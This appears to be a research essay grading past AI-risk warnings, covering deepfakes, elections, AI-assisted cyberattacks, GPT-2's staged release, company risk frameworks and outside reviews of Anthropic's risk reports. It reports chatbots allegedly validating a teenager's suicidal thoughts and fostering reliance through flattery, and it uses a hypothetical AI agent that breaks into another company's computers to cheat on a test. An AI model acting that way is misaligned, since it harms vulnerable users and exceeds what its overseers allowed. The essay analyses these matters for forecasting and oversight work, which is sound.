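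The early evidence fits this well. Deeptrace's *Mapping the deepfake landscape* (2019) reports 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost double the number seven months earlier. Of these, 96% were pornography made without consent, which leaves fewer than 600 videos of all other kinds combined. According to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, every pornographic video in the count showed a woman. Deeptrace searched only English-language sources, and it had a commercial interest in the subject because it developed detection software. But a company hoping to alarm governments would have been unlikely to invent a figure that made political deepfakes look so rare.

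In early 2026 the same kind of abuse spread on X, one of the largest social networks. Users asked Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs, and the images appeared in public replies. Chesney and Citron had named the harm, the medium and the sort of person responsible, but not who would supply the tool. Li and colleagues found that every tool they could identify behind a sexual deepfake was built on an open-source model. Brundage and colleagues had hoped that platforms would help control misuse, and cited Reddit's crackdown on deepfakes as a modest success, but the company that ran X had also made Grok.

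How much credit Chesney and Citron deserve is debatable, because people were already making sexual deepfakes when the two wrote. Someone who assumed that people would keep using the technology the same way would have been right about its main use. Chesney and Citron emphasized that deepfakes would "migrate far beyond the pornography context," but in 2019 very few had. They mostly showed foresight by recognizing how serious the existing abuse was when many other people were worrying about foreign spies.

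*Disinformation on Steroids*, which Chesney and Citron wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gives a short version of their argument that leaves out sexual deepfakes. Its examples are a deepfake of a candidate shortly before an election, a faked recording of Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin, and a faked Israeli atrocity. Its remedies include economic sanctions and cyber operations against foreign powers, which suggests that foreign governments were central to this version of the warning.

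A critic who read only the short version would conclude that Chesney and Citron had missed the main harm. That would be a fair criticism of what foreign-policy readers were told, but it would be unfair to them as forecasters, because a forecaster's record includes everything they published. A grader who gives them credit for the longer article also has to grade the rest of it, including the scenarios in which a rival ruins an athlete's prospects with a fake video just before a sports draft and a false announcement reports a missile strike on Los Angeles.

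### Elections

The political warnings were mainly about deceiving voters. Brundage and colleagues described realistic fake videos of leaders making inflammatory remarks, and automated messages tailored to individual voters in swing districts. In the longer article, Chesney and Citron wrote that well-timed fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later." That is a strong claim about severity, but it can't be proven wrong because it has no deadline.

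People tried to deceive voters with AI, though less than many had expected. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's list of AI use in the 2024 elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In many of these, campaigns were improving their own material, and in one, a candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters. Four of the other 39 were financial scams, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception.

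Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated that each deceptive item would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. This suggests that AI wasn't necessary for the deception, but it doesn't show that the same people would have hired an actor or a video editor without it. They had predicted that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, so they were partly grading their own prediction. It helps that someone else had compiled the list, although Kapoor and Narayanan decided which cases counted as deceptive.

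Other researchers reached similar conclusions. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, told a parliamentary committee that it had found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports that the institute's researchers found only 16 confirmed viral cases during the British general election, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) likewise found that most deepfakes came from obscure accounts and reached few people.

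Deepfakes may still have had an effect. Researchers would struggle to detect a small change in a close election, and deepfakes could also do harm without changing votes. UKTN's *AI content amplified harmful narratives in year of elections, report claims* (2024) describes a year-long Turing Institute study which found that deceptive AI content had amplified conspiracy theories. But the warnings about severity have so far held up poorly. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that very similar fears before the 2020 US election weren't borne out either.

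Researchers disagree about why there was so little successful deception. The Turing Institute attributes it to the small amount of misleading AI content and to viewers who often already agreed with it. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar argument about demand, and add that AI makes false content cheaper to produce but not to distribute. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) argues instead that influencers, consultants and other creators made their use of AI obvious or flattering to limit legal and reputational damage. If so, these precautions may have prevented some of the predicted harm, and the warnings deserve a little more credit than the outcome suggests.

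The warnings were also partly wrong about who would be responsible. The best-known American case of 2024 was a phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. An American political consultant arranged it, and the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million. Anyone who expected a foreign video was wrong about both the source and the medium. Chesney and Citron did much better in their longer article, where they mentioned fake audio and expected individuals and private groups to interfere as well as states. Even in 2019, the two political cases Deeptrace singled out were an alleged government cover-up in Gabon and a smear campaign in Malaysia.

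By the 2026 midterms, American campaigns and their allies were paying for AI-made content themselves. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) attributes about 90% of those ads to Republican-affiliated groups. The total was over 3,000 times as high as in 2024, but this implies that the 2024 total was at most about $62,000. The 2026 total covers ads that used AI as a substitute for stock footage as well as deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate, so it doesn't measure spending on deception.

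The Foreign Policy Research Institute's (FPRI) warning looks more accurate after the midterms than it did when judged only against sexual deepfakes. Its 2019 list of likely domestic culprits included political action groups, which is close to what happened. Whether the midterm ads belong to the predicted harm class depends on whether they deceived anyone. A computer-generated crowd in the background of a campaign ad is very different from a fake confession.

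Which precautions work also depends on who the actor is. Sanctions won't stop a campaign that buys its ads openly, but a disclosure law might. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) notes that most state laws on political deepfakes require disclosure and don't restrict the content. Many advertisers seem to have ignored that requirement or not to have been subject to it. According to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026), more than 70% of 220 videos made at least partly with AI didn't disclose its use.

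### Cyberattacks

Brundage and colleagues' main worry about cyberattacks was that AI would save attackers labor. To write a convincing email to a particular victim, a skilled person has to research that victim's friends and interests, so attackers had to choose between a few careful attacks and many crude ones. If AI did the research and writing, they could carry out many careful attacks. The report made similar predictions about finding software flaws and about hacking itself. In early 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI attack, but they thought there would probably be one soon.

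Some well-documented cases come from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), the company described a criminal who had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. Three months later, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it described a group that it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had tried to break into about 30 targets to spy on them, and succeeded in only a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work.

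Anthropic isn't a neutral source, because its evidence supports a warning in the 2018 report that two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had co-written. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is more independent. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the centre found "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel.

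The 2018 report gets an excellent grade for mechanism, since "faster, cheaper and more persistent" is close to what it predicted. It was also right that the actors would include both criminals and states, but this is less impressive because it listed states, criminals, terrorists and lone individuals, which left out few possible attackers.

It did less well on modality. Brundage and colleagues expected attackers to use reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, to develop attacks that could evade security software. In the documented cases, attackers mostly used general-purpose language models that other people had built. Giving the report credit because AI companies use reinforcement learning to train those models seems too generous. The report described attackers learning from their own attempts, so a defender who took it literally would have been watching for something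 else.

Whether the report was right about new kinds of attack depends on what "new" means. The NCSC was referring to the techniques, which it considered familiar. Brundage and colleagues included automated hacking among their examples of novel attacks, so by their definition an AI agent that carries out most of a familiar break-in may well qualify. The NCSC's stricter definition is probably more useful to defenders, who need to know whether their existing precautions will work. The NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

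That finding also complicates the report's condition that its forecast applies "absent the development of adequate defenses." It is fairer to treat the condition as met if adequate defenses existed but the victims hadn't used them, even though a literal reading would void the forecast. Brundage and colleagues had complained that most computer users remained vulnerable to simple attacks despite years of warnings, so they clearly didn't think that inventing a defense was enough.

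The evidence on attribution is mixed. Anthropic could investigate the spying campaign because the attackers were using its service. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no record of that use with an AI company. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent attacks that are easy to trace, so they can't show that the prediction about attribution was wrong.

The report gives figures for severity only in its fictional scenarios. In one, tens of millions of people each pay €300 to recover their data from malicious software, for a total of billions of euros. The cases Anthropic described were far smaller, but a grader shouldn't mark the report down for the difference, because the scenario is fiction.

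If a grader treats the five years as a deadline, that deadline passed in February 2023. Anthropic detected the spying campaign about two and a half years later, in September 2025. Even the 30% margin that Fye and colleagues allowed would have extended the deadline only to August 2024. Criminals were quicker to use fake voices. The 2018 report had predicted that attackers would use synthetic speech to impersonate people, and in 2019 Deeptrace noted reports of attackers doing this to businesses and governments.

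Some people expected AI attacks much sooner. Brundage and colleagues cite a survey in which 62% of attendees at Black Hat, a security conference, thought attackers would use AI within 12 months. Nobody can say with confidence whether they were right, because a victim often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, ordinary automation or many people working by hand.

### The grades

The table lists grades for each warning by harm class and then by route. None of the warnings included a numerical probability, so the grades are in words.

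| Warning | Harm class | Route | Severity and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will use deepfakes to deceive voters (Brundage and colleagues; Chesney and Citron) | Right about attempts | Partly right. Domestic consultants and campaigns were responsible for prominent cases, and much of the AI use was open | No good evidence of a changed result; no deadline |
| Ordinary users will make sexual deepfakes, mostly of women (*Deep Fakes*) | Right | Right, except that a major AI company also supplied a tool | No figure; already happening |
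| Attackers will impersonate people with synthetic speech (Brundage and colleagues) | Right | Right | No figure; reported by 2019 |
| AI will make familiar cyberattacks cheaper and more common (Brundage and colleagues) | Right | Mostly right. Attackers used general-purpose models | No figure; later than "soon" suggests |
| AI will make new kinds of cyberattack possible (Brundage and colleagues) | Right, if any AI-assisted attack counts | Wrong so far by the NCSC's standard, arguably right by the report's own | No figure; no deadline |

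Every warning passes when graded by harm class, but this is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because almost anyone could have predicted that criminals and propagandists would use AI. The grades for route better separate good forecasts from obvious ones. Brundage and colleagues' prediction about fake voices deserves more credit than their prediction about new cyberattacks, although both pass on harm class.

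### What incident databases leave out

AI incident databases seem like a good way to check whether misuse is as common as these warnings implied. Malicious use contributed to 40% of the 499 generative AI incidents that Li and colleagues coded. Most of the people harmed were not using the system themselves. Harms to autonomy, the largest category, affected non-users in all but one case. Many of these harms involved impersonation, such as criminals using deepfakes of executives to defraud their companies.

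This finding supports the warnings, but it depends on which technology is studied. Li and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds. In that analysis, most harms were not malicious, and the great majority fell on the person using the system. The 2018 report was about AI in general, so a grader could reasonably use either set of results, and the two lead to opposite conclusions about how central malicious use has been.

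Text systems were involved in 219 of Li and colleagues' incidents, compared with 93 for images, 76 for video, 49 for audio and 62 for combinations. Malicious use was the most common failure for every type except text. Many of the text incidents involved a system making things up, which is outside the scope of warnings about malicious use.

These counts also depend on the quality of the reports behind them. Besides the press's preference for sensational cases, Li and colleagues mention that companies have little reason to publicize problems they find in their own products. People who secretly use AI at work or in their studies have reason to keep quiet too. When a report didn't establish whether anyone had been hurt, the researchers assumed the worst plausible outcome. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, they coded the case as though the advice had been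 wrong.

Editors of AI incident databases have trouble deciding what counts as one incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, describe a collection of more than 750 incidents drawn from over 3,000 outside reports. One entry covers a single deepfake aimed at Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, while another covers Russia's use of AI in its campaigns to weaken Western support for Ukraine. Journalists often merge many events into one story, and the editors may not have enough detail to separate them. Harms that build up slowly or affect a whole society are even harder to record.

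A database entry can therefore show that harm has come by a predicted route, but the number of entries is a poor measure of how common that harm is. For example, about 500 people reported sexual deepfake abuse in the RMIT survey alone, roughly as many as all the incidents, of every kind, that Li and colleagues found in two databases.

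## How AI companies have graded their own warnings

AI companies also warn about their own products, and they are often the only ones with the data to grade those warnings. Several publish frameworks that list the risks they track and, for each risk, the levels of ability (thresholds) at which they promise extra precautions. These lists are forecasts of a sort. A company that tracks a risk implies that its models may soon be able to cause serious harm in that way, and that the risks it leaves out are less urgent. Its thresholds also imply that models below them are reasonably safe.

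### GPT-2 and the fear of fake text

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator that could write several coherent paragraphs on many subjects. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam or phishing. The list also includes "other applications we can't yet anticipate," which deserves no credit because it would cover any misuse. The list gives no probabilities or deadlines.

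OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2 at first. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, so that it could look for misuse at each stage. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes this search. OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums where people had organized disinformation and hate campaigns, and they consulted security experts. They found people discussing misuse, but not writing code for it. Most of these people seemed to know little about machine learning, and the researchers thought press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the discussion.

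In its six-month follow-up in August, OpenAI reported an experiment by researchers at Cornell University. In one group, 72% of people found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. The company said such results made it more cautious. In November, OpenAI reported that people gave the full model's writing an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already released, and said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. Both reactions are reasonable, but in May the company had listed the factors it would weigh without naming a score that would stop a release. Comparing each version only with the one before also makes each increase look small, even though the score had risen from 6.07 for the version released in May to 6.91 for the full model.

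In November, OpenAI reported that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far." This was honest, and the company acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat, but the finding doesn't settle much. OpenAI was still withholding the full model while it looked for misuse, so the finding mostly covered weaker versions. Its methods were also best at detecting amateurs. Solaiman and colleagues considered state-backed groups the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2 and the hardest to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with it.

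People later misused language models in the ways OpenAI had listed, though mainly with GPT-2's successors. In May 2024 the company reported that it had disrupted five covert influence campaigns, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, whose operators had used its models to write comments and articles. It said the campaigns didn't seem to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using the models.

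The 2019 warning was therefore right about the type of harm, though that was easy to guess. Whether it was right about the model depends on which sentence one grades. OpenAI withheld GPT-2, and that model seems to have done little harm. But the stated concern was about "large language models" in general, which includes later ones.

The February post said little about actors beyond noting that some were political. Solaiman and colleagues were more specific and more perceptive. They expected someone to eventually build an easy public interface for producing text in bulk, which unskilled people could misuse, and called this a substantial threat whose timing was hard to predict. OpenAI itself opened an interface to GPT-3 the next year. Shevlane's thesis *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, based on 42 interviews, treats that interface as another attempt to control risk. This is fair, because a company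 that runs a model on its own computers can ban abusive customers, but it can't ban people who have downloaded the model.

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 can't be graded on timing because it had no date. If withholding the model implied that serious misuse was months away, the warning was a false alarm. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that threats from less skilled actors were "not as immediate as we previously thought," but OpenAI hadn't published how immediate it had thought they were, so nobody can tell how much its view changed.

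### Whether the caution was cheap

Many people criticized OpenAI. EFF, a digital-rights group, took no position on whether the company should have withheld the model, but objected to OpenAI "hinting about dangers without backing them up." Others accused the company of seeking publicity. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, discusses that accusation and the model's technical merits, which had shocked him. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to release the model, describes a flurry of press coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release." That claim is stronger than OpenAI's, since the company had called its decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

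The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defends OpenAI's decision to withhold the model by arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that researchers need to get used to considering misuse before they publish. The simplest defense is that waiting did little harm and a release could not be undone. If the harm that a delay might prevent is 100 times as bad as the delay, the delay is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 1% chance of preventing that harm. OpenAI could have thought misuse quite unlikely and still have been right to wait, so its decision is weak evidence of how likely it thought misuse was.

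But the delay could have had only a limited effect. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University had published a similar model. The nine months gave researchers time to study how to detect machine-written text, but made little difference to propaganda campaigns five years later. The delay was probably a sensible precaution, and should get a better grade than the forecast behind it.

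### Persuasion and emotional reliance

In December 2023 OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which covered four kinds of catastrophic risk. One was persuasion, the risk that text or conversation produced by a model would lead people to change their beliefs or act on them. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025, when it said it would track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including rules for how its models behave, a ban on using them for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

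These reasons are defensible if the worry is propaganda, which usually works slowly, can often be rebutted, and is hard to measure. The limited effect of election deepfakes also supports them. But a list limited to sudden or irreversible catastrophes leaves out harms that build up in individual users, even when many are affected.

Evidence of such a harm soon appeared. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and drawn him away from his family. OpenAI denied responsibility. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, several of them over suicides. In October OpenAI had estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.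 ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so each figure represents about 1.2 million people. These estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused the users' distress, since many of them would have had such thoughts anyway, and some may have found the chatbot helpful.

Some of these harms fit the risk OpenAI had tracked better than others. If a chatbot encouraged someone to hurt themselves, the 2023 definition of persuasion covers it, because the person acted on what a model wrote. Emotional reliance fits less well. People often grow attached to a chatbot because it agrees with them, which is nearly the opposite of persuasion. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category and, later that month, withdrew a ChatGPT update for being too flattering.

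The precautions also differ. A ban on political campaigning does not keep a lonely teenager from becoming reliant on a chatbot. Parental controls and breaks in long conversations would be more useful. One of OpenAI's persuasion tests compared its models' arguments with replies people had written on a Reddit forum for changing others' minds, and a model could do badly on that test and still keep a user talking for months. Reliance is therefore best graded as a different harm, and the cases of alleged encouragement as near misses.

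OpenAI deserves some credit for warning about reliance elsewhere. In its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, it said users might form social relationships with the AI and have less need for human company. But it never made emotional reliance a tracked category with a threshold. A grader who looked only at the framework would conclude that the company had missed the harm, when it had noticed it and given it a lower priority.

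### Forecasting a company's own ratings

The removal of persuasion also affected forecasters outside OpenAI. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, had asked them whether OpenAI's rating for each of its four risks would rise during 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, analyzed all 421 survey responses. The table adds a Brier score for each median forecast.

| Risk | Rise in OpenAI's rating | Median forecast | Result | Brier score |
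|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | None |

The average of the three scores is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. If OpenAI had kept the persuasion category, the average of all four scores would have been 0.23 if it had not raised the rating and 0.28 if it had. Whether the forecasters did better than answering 50% therefore depended on the persuasion question, which could not be scored because OpenAI had dropped the category. Even four questions are too few to show much about the forecasters' skill.

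The weapons forecast is the most interesting because the forecasters took AI risk seriously. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every human job would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. A model could reach OpenAI's "high" rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by meaningfully helping someone with basic training make a known one. Many forecasters argued that the first was unlikely, and Epoch AI's analyst thinks they were right. They also doubted the second, but the question resolved yes by that route.

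Some forecasters may also have expected OpenAI to be reluctant to report a higher risk. They had good reason to consider this, because OpenAI chose the risks, wrote the thresholds, ran many of the tests and announced the results. Predicting a company's rating partly means predicting how the company will behave, since it could keep a rating low to avoid scrutiny or costly safeguards, or raise one out of caution. OpenAI first applied the high rating for biological and chemical risks in July 2025 as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. That was prudent, but it makes the rating a weaker measure of what the model could do. None of the four questions covered whether anyone had been hurt.

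### What developers list and what goes wrong

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the risks developers list with harms in the news. They collected about 460,000 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where companies and individuals share AI models. A model card is a document that describes a model and its limits. Only 14% of the cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no substantive content, usually because the developer had left the template unfilled.

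The researchers used a language model to extract 37,401 mentions of risks from the rest and sort them into seven categories. They did the same with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, and compared both with 967 risks that researchers had described in the MIT AI Risk Repository. The table shows four of the categories as a share of each source.

| Category | Developers' cards | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
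|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical failures, which together made up about 80% of their mentions of risk but only half of the incidents. Rao and colleagues call the developers' limited attention to malicious use a blind spot, and suggest that misuse is hard to foresee because it depends on unpredictable human behavior. Companies' securities filings had a similar gap, since they mostly left out harms to society.

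This may be too generous to developers, since fraud is a fairly predictable use for software that imitates people. It may also be too harsh, because the percentages measure how much attention developers gave a risk, not whether they foresaw it. Someone who shares a model for sorting photographs of leaves has no reason to mention fraud. The researchers also counted copied text each time it appeared, so a few popular cards have a large influence, and they didn't check whether a card came before the incidents it was compared with.

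Recorded incidents are an imperfect test of warnings because a grader could mistake an early warning for an excessive one, as the row on overreliance shows. In January 2025, this category made up 7% of the researchers' list but 2% of incidents. Rao and colleagues called the researchers forward-looking because slow harms take longer to reach the news, and the lawsuits later that year suggest that this judgment was right.

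Many of the entries were also too vague to grade. One developer listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk of a video model, but realistic faces could lead to fraud, sexual abuse, election interference or no harm at all.

### Outside graders

One solution is to have someone else do the grading. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. The company had relied on a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it. A grader who checked only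 whether the conclusion was right would have missed the problems with Anthropic's evidence.

In its next report, in August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment (the risk that models pursue goals nobody intended) from "very low" to "low," according to a commentary also titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for misuse. The company deserves credit for regrading itself in public, though its earlier grade had been too favorable.

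Readers also need to know why a company rates a risk as low. A risk that is low because the company's safeguards work may stay low as models improve, but one that is low because the models aren't capable enough will probably rise.

In October, three METR researchers reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight." Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, but readers can't know whether a harsher review would have appeared.

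METR had much more access for a second review, in November, but readers could check less of it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers. METR was still allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

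The accompanying review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2," while the private version said the true figure might plausibly exceed two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement was defensible, but someone who read only that sentence could easily have assumed a much lower figure, such as 1.3.

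A company can also choose a grader that is unlikely to embarrass it. In one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude, the company's own model, reviews the assessment of misalignment. Claude may well catch mistakes, but it can't independently judge whether models like itself are trustworthy. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access to new models, partly so that auditors needn't fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. A board like this would also be a good way to choose who reviews risk reports.

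### What a fair self-assessment would publish

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they don't make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. A company could partly meet her objection without waiting for better science.

An AI company could begin each report by listing every risk and threshold from the previous one, including those it has since dropped. OpenAI could have gone on publishing a persuasion rating until the end of 2025 even if it no longer used the rating to decide on releases. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research between its two reports. A company that changes a threshold should grade itself against both the old and new versions at least once, so readers can see whether the change affected the result.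 When a measurement is close to a threshold, the company should publish the number.

A company should grade what its model can do separately from the harm people have suffered. It should also report serious harms that were never on its list of risks, as OpenAI did with its October 2025 estimates. Those estimates would be more useful if OpenAI repeated them every year with the same definitions. A company should say where it looked for misuse and where it couldn't look, which Solaiman and colleagues did well in 2019. It should also name its outside reviewers and say who chose them and what they were not allowed to see or publish.

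Companies have understandable reasons to resist publishing all this. Competitors can learn from the details, and lawyers can quote an admission in court. A company that publishes it will also look worse than one that publishes nothing, unless people comparing the two avoid counting a missing answer as a no, the mistake Anthropic made with its survey.

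## Whether a harm supports the theory behind the warning

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about risk but found its evidence inadequate. A grader can similarly judge a warning's forecast separately from the theory behind it. If a forecaster correctly predicts a harm but is wrong about its cause, the forecast deserves credit, even if the mistake is a reason to trust the theory less.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an event supports one theory over another. It is the probability of the event if the first theory is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Suppose the power theory is that AI agents will come to want power for its own sake, and the cheating theory is that they will mainly cheat on the tasks people give them. The probability that an AI agent will break into another company's computers without instructions by some date is 0.8 under the power theory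 and 0.6 under the cheating theory. An agent then breaks in to look for the answers to a test. The probability of a break-in of that kind was only 0.05 under the power theory, but 0.4 under the cheating theory.

| Evidence | Power theory | Cheating theory | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the power theory, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks in | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4 to 3 for power | 57% |
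| An AI agent breaks in to cheat on a test | 0.05 | 0.4 | 8 to 1 for cheating | 11% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a harm of the predicted kind can be evidence against the theory behind the prediction. A grader who knows the motive should use only the bottom row, which already accounts for the break-in.

Someone who believed the power theory and reported 0.8 still forecast the break-in better, with a Brier score of 0.04 against 0.16 for the harm class. But a company trying to prevent the next break-in should now give more weight to the cheating theory.

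Likelihood ratios also reduce the problem of choosing how specifically to describe an event. Any event becomes improbable if a grader describes it in enough detail, but details that neither theory bears on cancel out of the ratio. For example, adding that the break-in happened on a Sunday divides both probabilities by seven and leaves the ratio at eight to one.

The 0.05 is the weak point because few people who warn about AI write down how likely each route is under their theory. After the event, they may sincerely believe the figure was always 0.3, which would shrink the ratio from 8:1 to 4:3.

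### Predicting an event and explaining it afterwards

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether a theory gains more support from predicting an event than from accommodating it, which means the theory was built to fit an event its author already knew about. William Whewell thought prediction was a special test of a true theory, while John Maynard Keynes called its peculiar virtue "altogether imaginary" (Lipton 1998, in *Cambridge Contributions*).

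Lipton thinks an analogy with archery is a bad argument against accommodation, which means building a theory to fit evidence already known. In the analogy, one son hits a bullseye on the side of a barn, and another shoots at a bare barn and then paints a bullseye around his arrow. The second son deserves less credit for archery, but Lipton thinks the argument confuses the theory with the theorist. Contrary evidence would refute a theory regardless of when its author devised it.

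Graders of AI warnings can usefully judge both the person who gave the warning and the theory behind it. A grader deciding whom to trust should give little credit for claims fitted to a harm after it happened. To decide whether the theory is true, a grader has to ask how well it fits the evidence and how much its author had to change it to make it fit.

Lipton prefers predictions because theorists who already know the answer may bend a theory to reach it, perhaps without noticing, by adding complications. They couldn't know which complications to add if they didn't know the answer. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) similarly argue that because data contain errors, a theory that fits every past observation closely has probably fitted some of the errors too and will predict badly. They suggest that accommodation, or fitting a theory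 to known data, is a defective method only when nothing guards against this.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes an account by John Worrall that suits AI warnings well. Worrall divides a theory into a core and details that the core leaves open. Evidence that a scientist uses to fill in a detail supports the completed theory only if there is independent reason to believe the core. For example, the idea that AI systems will pursue goals nobody intended leaves open what those goals will be. If a theorist learns from an AI system's break-in that its goal was a high test score and adds this to the theory, the break-in is good evidence for the addition but may be no evidence for the core.

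Accommodation may also have an advantage. Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that data are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated if the theory came afterwards. Similarly, people who have publicly predicted a harm have a reason to describe an ambiguous incident as that harm.

### Did GPT-4 count against the older arguments?

Whether a harm supports a theory depends heavily on what the theory originally implied, as a dispute about misaligned AI shows. The dispute concerns value misspecification, which means giving an AI a goal that leaves out part of what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organizations to work on the dangers of advanced AI, once illustrated it with a machine that grants wishes. Someone wishes for their mother to be far from the center of a burning building, and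 the machine grants the wish in a way that kills her. His colleague Nate Soares used the broom in Disney's *Fantasia* that floods a room after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron.

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 was evidence against part of MIRI's case that alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) is hard. Barnett read MIRI's older writings as describing two hard problems. The first was to build something people could use that told good outcomes from bad about as well as a person can. The second was to make an AI care about the result. He argued that GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving the first, because it answered ethical questions sensibly and generally did what people meant. He concluded that MIRI's researchers should now consider alignment easier than they used to.

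Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied that they had never expected a very intelligent AI to have trouble understanding people. Yudkowsky said the complexity of human wishes mattered because all of it had to get into the AI's goals, and that predicting what humans approve of was a different and much easier task. Soares similarly recalled that the hard part in the old argument was making the AI care. Bensinger pointed out that MIRI had already denied, in its first research agenda in 2014, that the problem was AI being bad at language.

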